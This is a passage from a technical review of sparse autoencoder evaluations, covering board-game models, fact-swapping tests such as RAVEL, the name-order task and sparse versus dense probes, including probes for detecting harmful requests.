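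They counted a feature as found if a single latent detected it with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher value to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Only nine features passed, all of them about whether a square was empty. That is the easy part of the task, since a square outside the centre is empty until someone plays there. The best latent for the colour of a disc reached 0.86, on a corner square, where discs can never change colour.

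Commenters blamed the SAE and suggested a much larger dictionary, more training data and separate weights for the encoder and decoder, which had shared the same weights. Using separate weights and earlier layers raised the count to 33 of 180. The model was also weaker than the original, with an error rate on legal moves of 5% instead of 0.01%. But another group reported very similar results from SAEs of various sizes on the original model, so neither the weak model nor the small dictionary fully explains the results.

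One commenter raised a different objection, that single squares were the wrong thing to look for. The commenter argued that the sparsity penalty would push the SAE to learn latents for "A and B" and "A and not B" instead of a latent for A, even if the model represented A, as happened with composed latents in toy data. If so, combinations of latents should classify squares much better than single latents do. One of the SAE's latents fired when five squares in a row were all white. The report's author agreed that this explanation was possible, but replied that an SAE would still have a problem if its latents were interpretable but didn't match the obvious human description of the board.

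### Coverage and board reconstruction

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) introduced two scores that distinguish these possibilities. Both count a latent as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and off otherwise.

Coverage measures how well single latents match single features. For each feature, such as "my disc is on D3", the researchers find the latent with the highest F1, then average these scores over all features. Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together determine the board. Using 1,000 games with known boards, the researchers list for each latent the features that are present at least 95% of the time when it is on. On 1,000 new games, they predict every feature listed for at least one latent that is on, and compute the F1 of the whole predicted board.

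A made-up latent shows the difference. Suppose its maximum activation is 10 and the threshold is 20%, so it counts as on above 2. In 1,000 positions, my disc is on D3 in 250. The latent is on in 100 positions, and my disc is on D3 in 98 of them. Its precision is 0.98, but its recall is only 98/250, or about 0.39, so its F1 is 0.56. If no other latent has a higher F1 for D3, the score for D3 in the coverage average is only 0.56.

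For board reconstruction, the latent passes the 95% test, and other latents can cover the cases it misses. Suppose a second latent is right in 80 further positions and a third in another 60, each with two false alarms. Together the three find 238 of the 250 cases with six false alarms, for an F1 of 0.96. Board reconstruction can therefore score well despite splitting and composition, as long as some latent covers each case.

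For each game, the team trained more than 500 SAEs, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on the residual stream after layer 6. They also trained SAEs on versions of the models with random weights. The table gives the best scores for the contents of the squares.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
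| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The high reconstruction scores match the commenter's prediction that latents would classify squares better in combination. An appendix gives lower scores for chess, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but reconstruction is still higher. Unlike the readability scores, these tests also clearly separate trained models from random ones. For chess, that separation depended on leaving out pieces on their starting squares, because early in a game one can guess most of the board from the number of moves played. When the team included those pieces, the reconstruction score rose from 0.01 to 0.52 for an SAE on the first layer, which contains little information about the board.

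The Othello coverage score is probably too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reran the tests and found that the code leaves out the 64 features for empty squares but still divides by 192, so no SAE can score above 0.667. The published figures likely have the same fault. If so, the best SAE's coverage is about 0.78 instead of 0.52, and the random model's is about 0.41 instead of 0.27. An always-on latent would also score roughly 0.41, since a given square holds the current player's disc about a quarter of the time. Single latents therefore seem to track squares in Othello better than the original table suggests, though still much worse than probes.

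### The raw MLP activations

After submitting the paper, Karvonen ran both tests on the raw MLP activations of layer 6, treating each hidden unit as a latent. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post about the project, Karvonen reports that OthelloGPT's hidden units did surprisingly well on coverage. Karvonen does not say the same of ChessGPT, which implies that its hidden units did less well. On board reconstruction, the raw units also did surprisingly well, but the SAEs did better.

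The comparison favours the SAEs in two ways. Their scores are the best of hundreds of training runs, and each SAE had two or four times as many latents as the layer's 2,048 hidden units, which gave it more chances of a good match. On the other hand, the hidden units have a privileged basis, unlike the residual stream that the SAEs were trained on. The test therefore compares SAE latents and hidden units as places to look for the board state, and does not measure how much an SAE improves on the activations it was trained on.

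Later work by Singh and colleagues helps explain why OthelloGPT's hidden units did so well. They tried to predict each unit's activation from the board with a decision tree that asks at most four yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 units. Many of these units detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed diagonally by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own. A unit that fires only on this pattern identifies two discs with high precision, so it scores well on board reconstruction.

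The model uses these units. For each square, Singh and colleagues switched off the units that respond to one pattern that makes the square legal. Outside the middle of the board, this pushed the square's probability below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The effect is specific but far from complete, so the model must have other ways of recognising legal moves. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tested one specific set of rules for how discs change colour and reported mild evidence against the idea that single units carry out readable rules.

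Nobody has explained why the hidden units of ChessGPT did less well. One possible reason is that ChessGPT has the same number of hidden units as the Othello model but has more to represent. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, and so 768 combinations of piece and square, compared with 128 combinations of disc and square in Othello. ChessGPT must also learn chess notation and how people play.

### Later studies of Othello models

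Zhang (2026) claims in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* that sparse dictionaries have a large advantage over neurons. Zhang trained JumpReLU transcoders and SAEs on a model of 6-by-6 Othello and, like Singh and colleagues, described each latent with a decision tree. Replacing parts of the model with these dictionaries barely affected its accuracy on legal moves, which stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%. In layer 0, the trees predicted when a latent was active with an F1 above 0.99 for 58.1% of transcoder latents and 35.8% of SAE latents. By layer 5, these figures had fallen to 1.8% and 6.8%.

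The trees for raw neurons in Singh and colleagues' study reached an R² of only about 0.8, which Zhang attributes largely to polysemantic neurons. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two studies used different models and board sizes, and it is easier to predict whether a unit is active than how strongly. The results also differ by depth. In the 8-by-8 model, the units that follow rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, but in Zhang's model the latents in the late layers are the hardest to describe. A fair test would fit the same trees to the hidden units and the latents of one model.

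Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *How GPT learns layer by layer* that SAEs reveal more distinct features than linear probes do. They mapped which squares the best SAE latents detected, but for the probes they mapped how many hidden MLP units had weights similar to each probe direction. These maps measure different things, so a clearer pattern in one does not show that its method is better.

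They also found latents, mostly in layers 2 to 4, that seemed to detect stable discs, which can no longer change colour. The results varied between two training runs, and they acknowledge that these latents may instead combine simpler features, such as occupied edges and corners. Their definition makes this hard to rule out because a disc in a corner is always stable, so a latent that detects an occupied corner also perfectly detects stability there.

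Cao, Hindupur and Ba compared SAE latents with raw activations more directly. They replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and tried to detect it without training a classifier. Their method measures how far the activation vector moves from one token to the next, because these steps tend to be unusually short after an illegal move. On the raw residual stream after layer 5, the method had an AUROC of 0.68. They then applied it to the latent activations of eight SAE designs with similar sparsity. Several designs did better than the raw activations, and the best, a Gated SAE, reached about 0.75.

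The SAE thus made illegal moves easier to detect, without anyone having to interpret its latents. But the researchers needed labelled illegal moves to learn which of the eight designs was best. Their linear probe, trained on the raw activations with such labels, reached 0.94 on held-out games.

### When a latent stands for a pattern

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between coverage and reconstruction in chess to latents for configurations such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. When one such latent described in Karvonen's post is active, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3. When its activation exceeds half its maximum, there is also a 98% chance that a black bishop is on g4. A reader suggested that the latent might represent a chess opening, which would make "knight on f3" a correct but incomplete description.

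When this latent is off, the knight may still be on f3 as part of another pattern. To check, a researcher needs a list of all the latents that imply a knight on f3, which Karvonen and colleagues obtained from games with known boards. Their reconstruction score therefore depends on labels, as a probe does, and the probe is more accurate.

The SAEs also contained single latents for some more abstract chess concepts. The next table compares F1 scores for a few of them, with scores for SAEs on a random model in the last column.

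| Concept | Linear probe | SAE, coverage | SAE, reconstruction | Random model, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An *en passant* capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

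*En passant* is a rare pawn capture that is legal only immediately after certain moves, and an SAE found it without being trained to. The score for queens is much weaker evidence, since an SAE trained on a random model does almost as well. The ability to give check is a clear example of a concept that a probe can detect but the latents mostly miss. The probe itself is poor at detecting forks, where one piece attacks several others, so the model may not represent them linearly at all.

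Patterns may also be the right units for part of what these models compute. OthelloGPT has to track the contents of each square, but whether a move is legal depends on a line of squares, and many of the model's hidden units respond to such lines. A latent for a line would count against an SAE on coverage even if it matched a step in the model's computation. This problem could be worse in other games. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on Sudoku whose representation follows the larger structures that the rules constrain, rather than having one feature per cell, as in Othello. Scoring an SAE on that model cell by cell would therefore penalise it for finding the model's features.

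## Changing one fact about a city, and related intervention tests

A unit can reliably indicate a fact without being a good place to change it. To test this, researchers change a few units and check whether the model changes its answer to one question but keeps its answers to the others. In the version they have run most often on both latents and raw activations, they change a single fact about a city.

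### Moving Paris to Japan

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built the test, which also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It uses interchange interventions, in which a researcher gives some of a model's units the values they have on a different input. To move Paris to Japan while leaving it in Europe, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the units' values at the token "Tokyo".
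2. Run it on "Paris is a city in the country of", overwriting the chosen units at the token "Paris" with the recorded values. The answer should change from "France" to "Japan".
3. Do the same with "Paris is a city in the continent of". The answer should still be "Europe".

If the units are coordinates of an activation vector, the researcher copies their values from one vector to the other. With an SAE, the researcher encodes both vectors, copies the values of the chosen latents, decodes the result, and replaces the original vector with it. The test would be easy for an SAE with the following made-up latents, since swapping the first two is enough.

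| Latent | Paris | Tokyo | Paris after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Europe | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Asia | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Capital city | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In most versions of the test, a learned mask chooses the units. Each unit gets a number m between 0 and 1, and its new value is

(1 − m) × (value for Paris) + m × (value for Tokyo).

Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives the right answers and gradually pushes each one to 0 (keep) or 1 (swap). The SAE only supplies the candidate units, and training needs labelled examples to choose among them.

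The disentangle score averages two accuracies, how often the targeted fact changes as it should and how often the other facts stay the same. If the two cities differ in both country and continent, the trivial solutions of swapping the whole vector or swapping nothing each score at most 50%, because the first also changes the other facts and the second leaves the targeted fact unchanged.

Countries and continents are a hard case for SAEs because a city in Japan is always in Asia. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives India and Asia as an example of a pair that encourages absorption. If a latent for Japan has absorbed the Asia direction, swapping it in to change Paris's country will also change its continent to Asia. Splitting should do less harm, because the mask can select all the latents that a feature has split into.

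Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2 7B, using entities that were not in the training data. Swapping the whole residual stream vector scored 40.5%, swapping SAE latents scored 48.6%, and swapping single coordinates chosen by a mask scored 52.2%. The coordinates may have done better than the latents because they were selected by what happened when they were swapped, while the latents were selected by whether a linear classifier used them to predict the fact.

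The best results came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled swaps to learn new directions in the activation space instead of choosing among existing units. DAS scored 56.5%, and a version also trained to leave other facts unchanged scored 60.1%. Even the second version could not fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Some facts may therefore be entangled in the model itself, in which case no choice of units would separate them.

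### Four SAEs on GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of mask for latents and coordinates. They used 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent GPT-2 Small could correctly output. They paired every city with every city, which gave 1,600 swaps for each fact, and kept a fifth of the swaps for testing.

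The tests covered four public SAEs on the residual stream: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained both of its SAEs to preserve the model's final predictions, and one to also preserve the activations of later layers. The "neurons" in this paper are coordinates of the residual stream. DAS served as an upper reference. The table gives disentangle scores for changing the country while keeping the continent. It also shows how much of the model's knowledge of these cities survived SAE reconstruction alone, without any swap.

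| Units | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Knowledge left, layer 1 | Knowledge left, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream coordinates | 71 | 73 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 95% | 88% |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 56% | 77% |
| Apollo SAE, predictions only | 54 | 44 | 67% | 83% |
| Apollo SAE, predictions and later layers | 59 | 44 | 1% | 84% |
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100% | 100% |

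Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to match neurons. The OpenAI SAE scores two points higher than neurons at layer 1 and three points lower at layer 5, but neither difference means much with only 40 cities. The other three SAEs are clearly worse. This is a poor result for SAEs because residual stream coordinates are a weak baseline.

However, the coordinates may not have separated the two facts at all. At layer 1, the mask swapped nearly all of them (89%, or about 680 of 768) to change the country, but few (12%) to change the continent and keep the country. Answers about countries were right 96% and 97% of the time, but answers about continents only 46% and 48%.

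A mask that had learned nothing about continents could produce the same figures. When both cities are on the same continent, the continent answer is right whatever the mask does. Suppose 25 of the 40 cities were in Europe, eight in Asia and seven in North America. Then 46% of the pairs would share a continent, and swapping the whole vector would score about 73. The OpenAI SAE's figures for continents, 51% and 49%, nearly match those for the coordinates. If the real cities are distributed about this unevenly, the best SAE and the coordinates are tied because both failed, and we can't tell from the tie which is more useful.

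The OpenAI SAE's mask swapped roughly 70% of the active latents to change the country. It looks much more selective because only about 2% of the latents were active, so the mask swapped only 1.5% of the total. The share of units swapped is also a poor measure of selectivity, since DAS swapped 76% of its learned directions and still kept the continent right 93% of the time.

The DAS result suggests that the vector holds country and continent in separable directions, which neither the coordinates nor the latents align with. But the DAS score may be somewhat inflated, because the test pairs involve the same 40 cities as the training pairs. A rotation of 768 dimensions has nearly 300,000 adjustable values, so DAS could partly fit those cities. On new entities in Llama 2, DAS led the coordinate mask by only about four points.

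Reconstruction error explains some of the low SAE scores. At layer 1, the Bloom SAE's reconstruction alone destroyed almost half of the model's knowledge of these cities, so it could not have scored well however cleanly its latents separated the facts. But at layer 5, the Apollo SAEs preserved nearly as much knowledge as the OpenAI SAE, yet scored 26 points lower. According to the table, one SAE produced the right country after 86% of swaps, which is hard to believe because its reconstruction leaves only 1% of the knowledge.

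### Removing facts from Gemma 2

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that latents are better than neurons for studying facts. They compared latents with hidden MLP units in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using a collection of facts such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is Russian".

They first measured readability by how well GPT-4o-mini could predict a unit's activations. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged about 0.6 for latents from the residual stream after the MLP, four times the average for neurons. These averages exaggerate the gap because a fact typically activates many neurons, most of them weakly. Among the most active units, latents scored about 0.7 and neurons below 0.4. Karvonen and colleagues also found latents more readable than MLP neurons in Gemma, so this part of the result is probably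 correct.

Next, Chen and colleagues measured influence by removing units and recording the relative drop in the probability of the right answer. Removing the most active latents lowered that probability by about 85%, 1.9 times as much as removing the neurons most responsible for the answer. Removing a single latent lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as removing a single neuron.

The removal procedure favours latents. To remove a neuron, the team set its activation to zero and changed nothing else. To remove a latent, they encoded the activation vector, set the latent to zero, decoded the result and replaced the original vector with this reconstruction. They then compared the model's answer with its answer on the original vector, so any damage from the reconstruction counts as an effect of the latent.

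For example, suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.80 on the original vector and 0.40 on a reconstruction with every latent in place. Removing some latents lowers it to 0.12. The paper's measure gives (0.80 − 0.12)/0.80, or 85%, but removing the latents only caused the drop from 0.40 to 0.12, which is 70%. The problem is worse when only one latent is removed, because the vector still loses the full reconstruction error, whether or not that latent matters. A fairer test would subtract the latent's contribution from the original vector, or use the complete reconstruction as the baseline.

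Readers can't correct the published figures because the paper doesn't report how well the model answers from complete reconstructions. It is also unclear which SAEs the team used. The text names Gemma Scope, whose SAEs are JumpReLU, but an appendix lists training settings for an SAE with a sigmoid activation. The formula for removing latents decodes with the transpose of the encoder matrix, but another appendix describes a separate decoder. If the team did use the transpose, the reconstruction error could be large.

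The units also come from different parts of the model. A latent in the residual stream can carry information from many layers, whereas an MLP neuron adds only a small part of one layer's output. Latents from the MLP activations are a closer match to neurons, and removing them had about 1.7 times the effect of removing the neurons, though this figure still includes reconstruction error.

Another experiment avoided reconstruction by editing the models' weights. Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, then tried to erase them by setting some MLP weights to zero. They used either latents or neurons to choose the weights.

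| Result after erasure | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Private question no longer answered | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Reworded private question no longer answered | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated question still answered | 0.70 | 0.20 |

These approximate results favour latents by a wide margin, and unlike the removal test, this test penalises damage to other knowledge. But the latent method is meant to change individual weights, while the neuron method deletes every weight leading out of a neuron, so some of the advantage may come from finer edits. The description of the latent method also has a gap, because it uses a latent's number in the SAE as a row number in the weight matrix, although the two numbers are unrelated.

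### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Chaudhary and Geiger | Chen and colleagues, removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
| "Neurons" | Residual stream coordinates | Hidden MLP units |
| How latents were chosen | Mask trained on swaps | Strong activation |
| How neurons were chosen | Mask trained on swaps | Estimated effect on the answer |
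| Aim | Change one fact, keep another | Make the right answer less likely |
| Effect of reconstruction error | Lowers the SAE's score | Raises the SAE's score |

The choice of neurons cannot explain the disagreement, because the SAEs did better against hidden MLP units, which should be harder to beat than residual stream coordinates. Differences between the models and between the SAEs may explain some of it, since Gemma 2 stores far more facts than GPT-2 Small and the newer SAEs may be better. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

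The last two rows probably matter most. An SAE that ruined every activation would score nearly perfectly in the removal test and very low in Chaudhary and Geiger's city test. The city test is therefore better evidence about whether latents allow precise changes, even though it covers only 40 cities and a small model.

### Who gave what to whom

The city test checks for a distinction that people find natural, but a model may not represent facts that way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose a task for which researchers had already worked out much of what the model computes. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should answer "Mary". The model finds the repeated name and copies the other one. To do this, some of its attention heads track three attributes: the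 correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation should be close to the overall average plus three directions, one per attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted the Mary direction and added the Anna direction. This worked well, so someone who knows the right attributes can control these activations without an SAE.

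They then tried the same changes with SAE latents. An algorithm chose a few latents to remove and a few to add, to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from a prompt with the desired change. An edit succeeded if the model produced the same next token as it would have with that other prompt's activation. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass the test by replacing all of that information at once.

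In the 2024 version, SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained only on prompts from this task did better than SAEs trained on general web text, but neither gave the same control. All of these were standard ReLU SAEs. In the final version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) added Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the task. Removing one latent and adding one was now enough to compete with the supervised dictionary, especially for the TopK SAEs. An SAE with fixed random decoder directions did much worse, so the learned directions matter here. (In the causal editing test by Korznikov and colleagues, the random SAEs that matched ordinary ones could still adjust their decoder directions.)

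The newer SAEs had a considerable advantage because they were trained only on sentences of this one type, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, the same as the number of attributes. Results were worse for SAEs trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues tried to change which animal or sport a character liked in a small model trained on children's stories, using TopK SAEs trained on the same stories. Swapping up to eight latents had less effect than using the supervised directions. Training on general text is the relevant test for SAEs, because researchers who already know the task can use supervised directions instead.

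The edits also worked better when the algorithm could choose from all active latents than when it was limited to those that best matched the attribute, so a latent's apparent meaning was not always the best guide to the effect of changing it.

### One attribute, ten latents

Makelov and colleagues also found an unusually clear case of splitting. The order of the two names has only two possible values, so two latents should be enough, but in one attention head the SAEs used ten or more. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same name order, and these sets barely overlapped. The team could not find a meaning for any of these latents, whereas "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry" at least produces concepts.

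SAEs with different starting weights or different training data produced similar pieces more often than chance would predict, so the split was not just an accident of training. The team reproduced the effect with artificial activations scattered at random around two centres. An SAE with enough latents could always reach a lower loss than one with a single latent per centre, whatever the sparsity penalty or amount of data. The extra latents presumably help reconstruct the scatter.

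This kind of splitting makes it harder to choose latents by hand. Someone who found one of the ten latents would have no reason to connect it with the order of the names, and changing it would affect only a fraction of the sentences. An algorithm that picks latents separately for each sentence avoids this problem, which may be one reason the less restricted edits worked better.

SAEs also tended to miss an attribute when a slightly stronger one was present, which the paper calls occlusion. The same attention head represents both the answer and the repeated name, and removing either has about the same effect on the model's output. At the best sparsity setting, SAEs had a reasonably good latent for 81 to 85% of the names when they were the answer, but for only 5 to 10% when they were the repeated name. The directions for the repeated name are slightly shorter, and more latents for it appeared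 when the team artificially weakened the stronger attribute. An SAE can therefore have few or no latents for an attribute that affects the model's behaviour as much as the ones it does represent.

### Newer SAEs on the city test

Karvonen and colleagues ran the city test on Gemma 2 2B with seven SAE designs and up to 65,536 latents. The facts tested were a city's country, continent and language, and a Nobel laureate's country of birth, field and gender. Like Chaudhary and Geiger, they trained a mask to change one fact and keep the others, using half of the training examples for each aim.

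Among SAEs with about 40 to 200 active latents, the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest. This fits the idea that absorption is harmful, because these SAEs also have the least absorption. But scores kept rising with the number of active latents (L0), and the best came from SAEs with an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent. If so, researchers face a trade-off, because SAEs with few active latents are often easier to interpret.

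However, reducing absorption does not always help. SAEs trained with the penalty from *C²R* had much less absorption than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs but scored about the same on the city test. Either absorption of first letters is a poor guide to absorption of countries and continents, or other faults limit the score.

Reconstruction error is still a complication. In some of their other tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the error back after changing the latents, so that only the intended change affects the model. In the city test, adding it back often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02, so they left it out. The error for Paris probably still contains some information about France, which works against the swap.

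DAS and a mask, trained together with labels, reached 0.87 on this test. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 on the same model in the similar test by Korznikov and colleagues. Newer SAEs therefore still score clearly below supervised methods. Neither study includes a score for single neurons, so these figures don't show whether SAEs now outperform them.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does include neurons. It uses the same kind of learned mask on single coordinates, principal components and latents from public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It tests facts about cities and also variables in other tasks, such as whether to carry a one in addition. For 17 + 25, the model has to carry a one from 7 + 5. If a researcher replaces the units the mask selects for the carry with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. This tests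 a step in the model's computation more directly than changing a city's country but not its continent.

DAS did best in this benchmark, and SAE latents did no better than neurons. As in the GPT-2 study, "neuron" means any coordinate of a hidden vector, here mostly in the residual stream, so the SAEs again failed to beat a weak baseline. This result is stronger evidence than the earlier one because it covers larger models, newer SAEs and more tasks.

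In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition based on the benchmark. The only team that entered this part of the competition improved on earlier results with two methods that map activations into a few dimensions or use nonlinear functions. Both methods improved results by learning a better way to read a known variable from the raw activations, which an SAE trained without labels cannot do.

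## Detecting and steering known concepts

Researchers can use labels to train a probe or to find the SAE latents that best match a concept. Several studies have therefore given SAEs and raw-activation methods the same labels and compared how well they detect a concept or steer a model towards it. In most of these studies, the raw activations are whole residual stream vectors.

### Dense and sparse probes

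A dense linear probe uses the whole activation vector, while a k-sparse probe can use only k units, which may be neurons or sparse autoencoder latents. Researchers commonly build a sparse probe by comparing each unit's average activation on examples with and without the concept, keeping the k units with the largest differences, and fitting a logistic regression to those. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to see how closely a few MLP hidden neurons match a concept. Other researchers then applied the method to latents.

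To see how splitting affects a sparse probe, suppose an SAE has no latent for sport in general but eight for particular sports, each of which fires on all texts about its sport and no others. Football accounts for 30% of sports texts, basketball for 20%, baseball for 15%, tennis and golf for 10% each, and three other sports for 5% each.

| Latents used (k) | Sports texts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
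| 1 | 30% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 8 | 100% | 1 |

If the probe detects a share r of sports texts and no others, it scores a sports text above a non-sports text in a share r of comparisons and ties them in the rest, so its AUROC is r + (1 − r)/2. A dense probe avoids these misses if all sports texts share a direction in the model. A polysemantic neuron may fire on all sports texts but also on many others.

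A low score at k = 1 does not prove that the SAE is at fault, because a human concept may correspond to several of the model's features (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). For example, a model might have separate features for capital L and lowercase l but none for "the letter L" in general.

### Probes on 113 datasets

The broadest comparison is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to answer 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw activations.

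The team tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good baselines. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When training data was plentiful and balanced, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

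They had expected latents to be more useful when the data was poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful units is less able to fit noise. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes were now selected for up to 40 datasets, but still did not improve results on average. They also tested flipping up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels would also contain errors, they compared logistic regression directly with a 128-latent probe, and logistic regression did better on average.

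Logistic regression also usually did better on eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. In one task, recognising the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The SAE may have split the concept by language, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

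The study also does not show that splitting explains the results overall. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts more, but dictionary size made little difference to how well the probes performed. Allowing more active latents per input helped. Newer SAE designs seemed slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

In a later project on detecting biology-related misuse, Bricken and colleagues reported a small advantage for latents. They took each latent's highest value in the prompt and, for their baseline, did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations, which is a weak baseline without a privileged basis. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the method on 60 datasets. Latents pooled this way beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for latents read only at the last token. When the team added a raw-activation probe that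 learns which tokens to weight, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes this as a recurring pattern in which early gains for SAEs disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

These datasets have also made the benchmarks for SAEs more reliable. The original sparse-probing test in SAEBench uses five datasets, while a newer version, sae-probes, uses all 113. Chanin ran both tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For one-latent probes, the accuracies from two single runs must differ by 0.035 on the original test for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.004 on sae-probes. Sae-probes was the most reliable test Chanin examined, but even it had trouble distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. Two other tests, which remove latents and measure how a probe's predictions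 change, often gave lower scores as an SAE's training progressed, and Chanin recommends against using them. A small lead for one SAE design on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. They combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a harmful request contained. To test generalisation, they used different datasets, jailbreaks and kinds of harmless prompt from those in training.

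A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did nearly as well as the dense probe on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. The team had expected the dense probe to do worse on new prompts because it would rely more on accidental patterns in the training data. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe.

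Reconstruction error explains part of the result. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones, so the SAE had lost relevant information before anyone selected latents. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, the SAE may lack some of the right latents, or it may represent misleading patterns just as well as the true ones. They list absorption among the known faults of SAEs but did not test whether it or splitting caused the failure.

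The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, citing this result, other negative results and the known faults of latents. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour in models. They also concluded that linear probes could monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

In the discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment was not a good test of SAEs. He argued that even if latents matched a model's concepts perfectly, a probe using only a few of them might not generalise better than a dense one. On this view, the result is evidence against the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. A co-author of the post replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested they had failed to find the right concept. Another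 commenter suggested that an SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the datasets' definition, and that predicting whether the model will refuse a request would then be a fairer test.

These objections matter for judging whether latents match the model's concepts, but not for choosing a detector when labelled examples are available.

Marks thought it would be fairer to SAEs to have a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using OpenAI's o1 model instead of a person. For two of their shifted datasets, keeping only the most relevant of eight latents raised the AUROC on new examples by 0.024 and 0.052. The probes' AUROC had dropped by much more than this on the new examples, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

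### Finding flaws in the data

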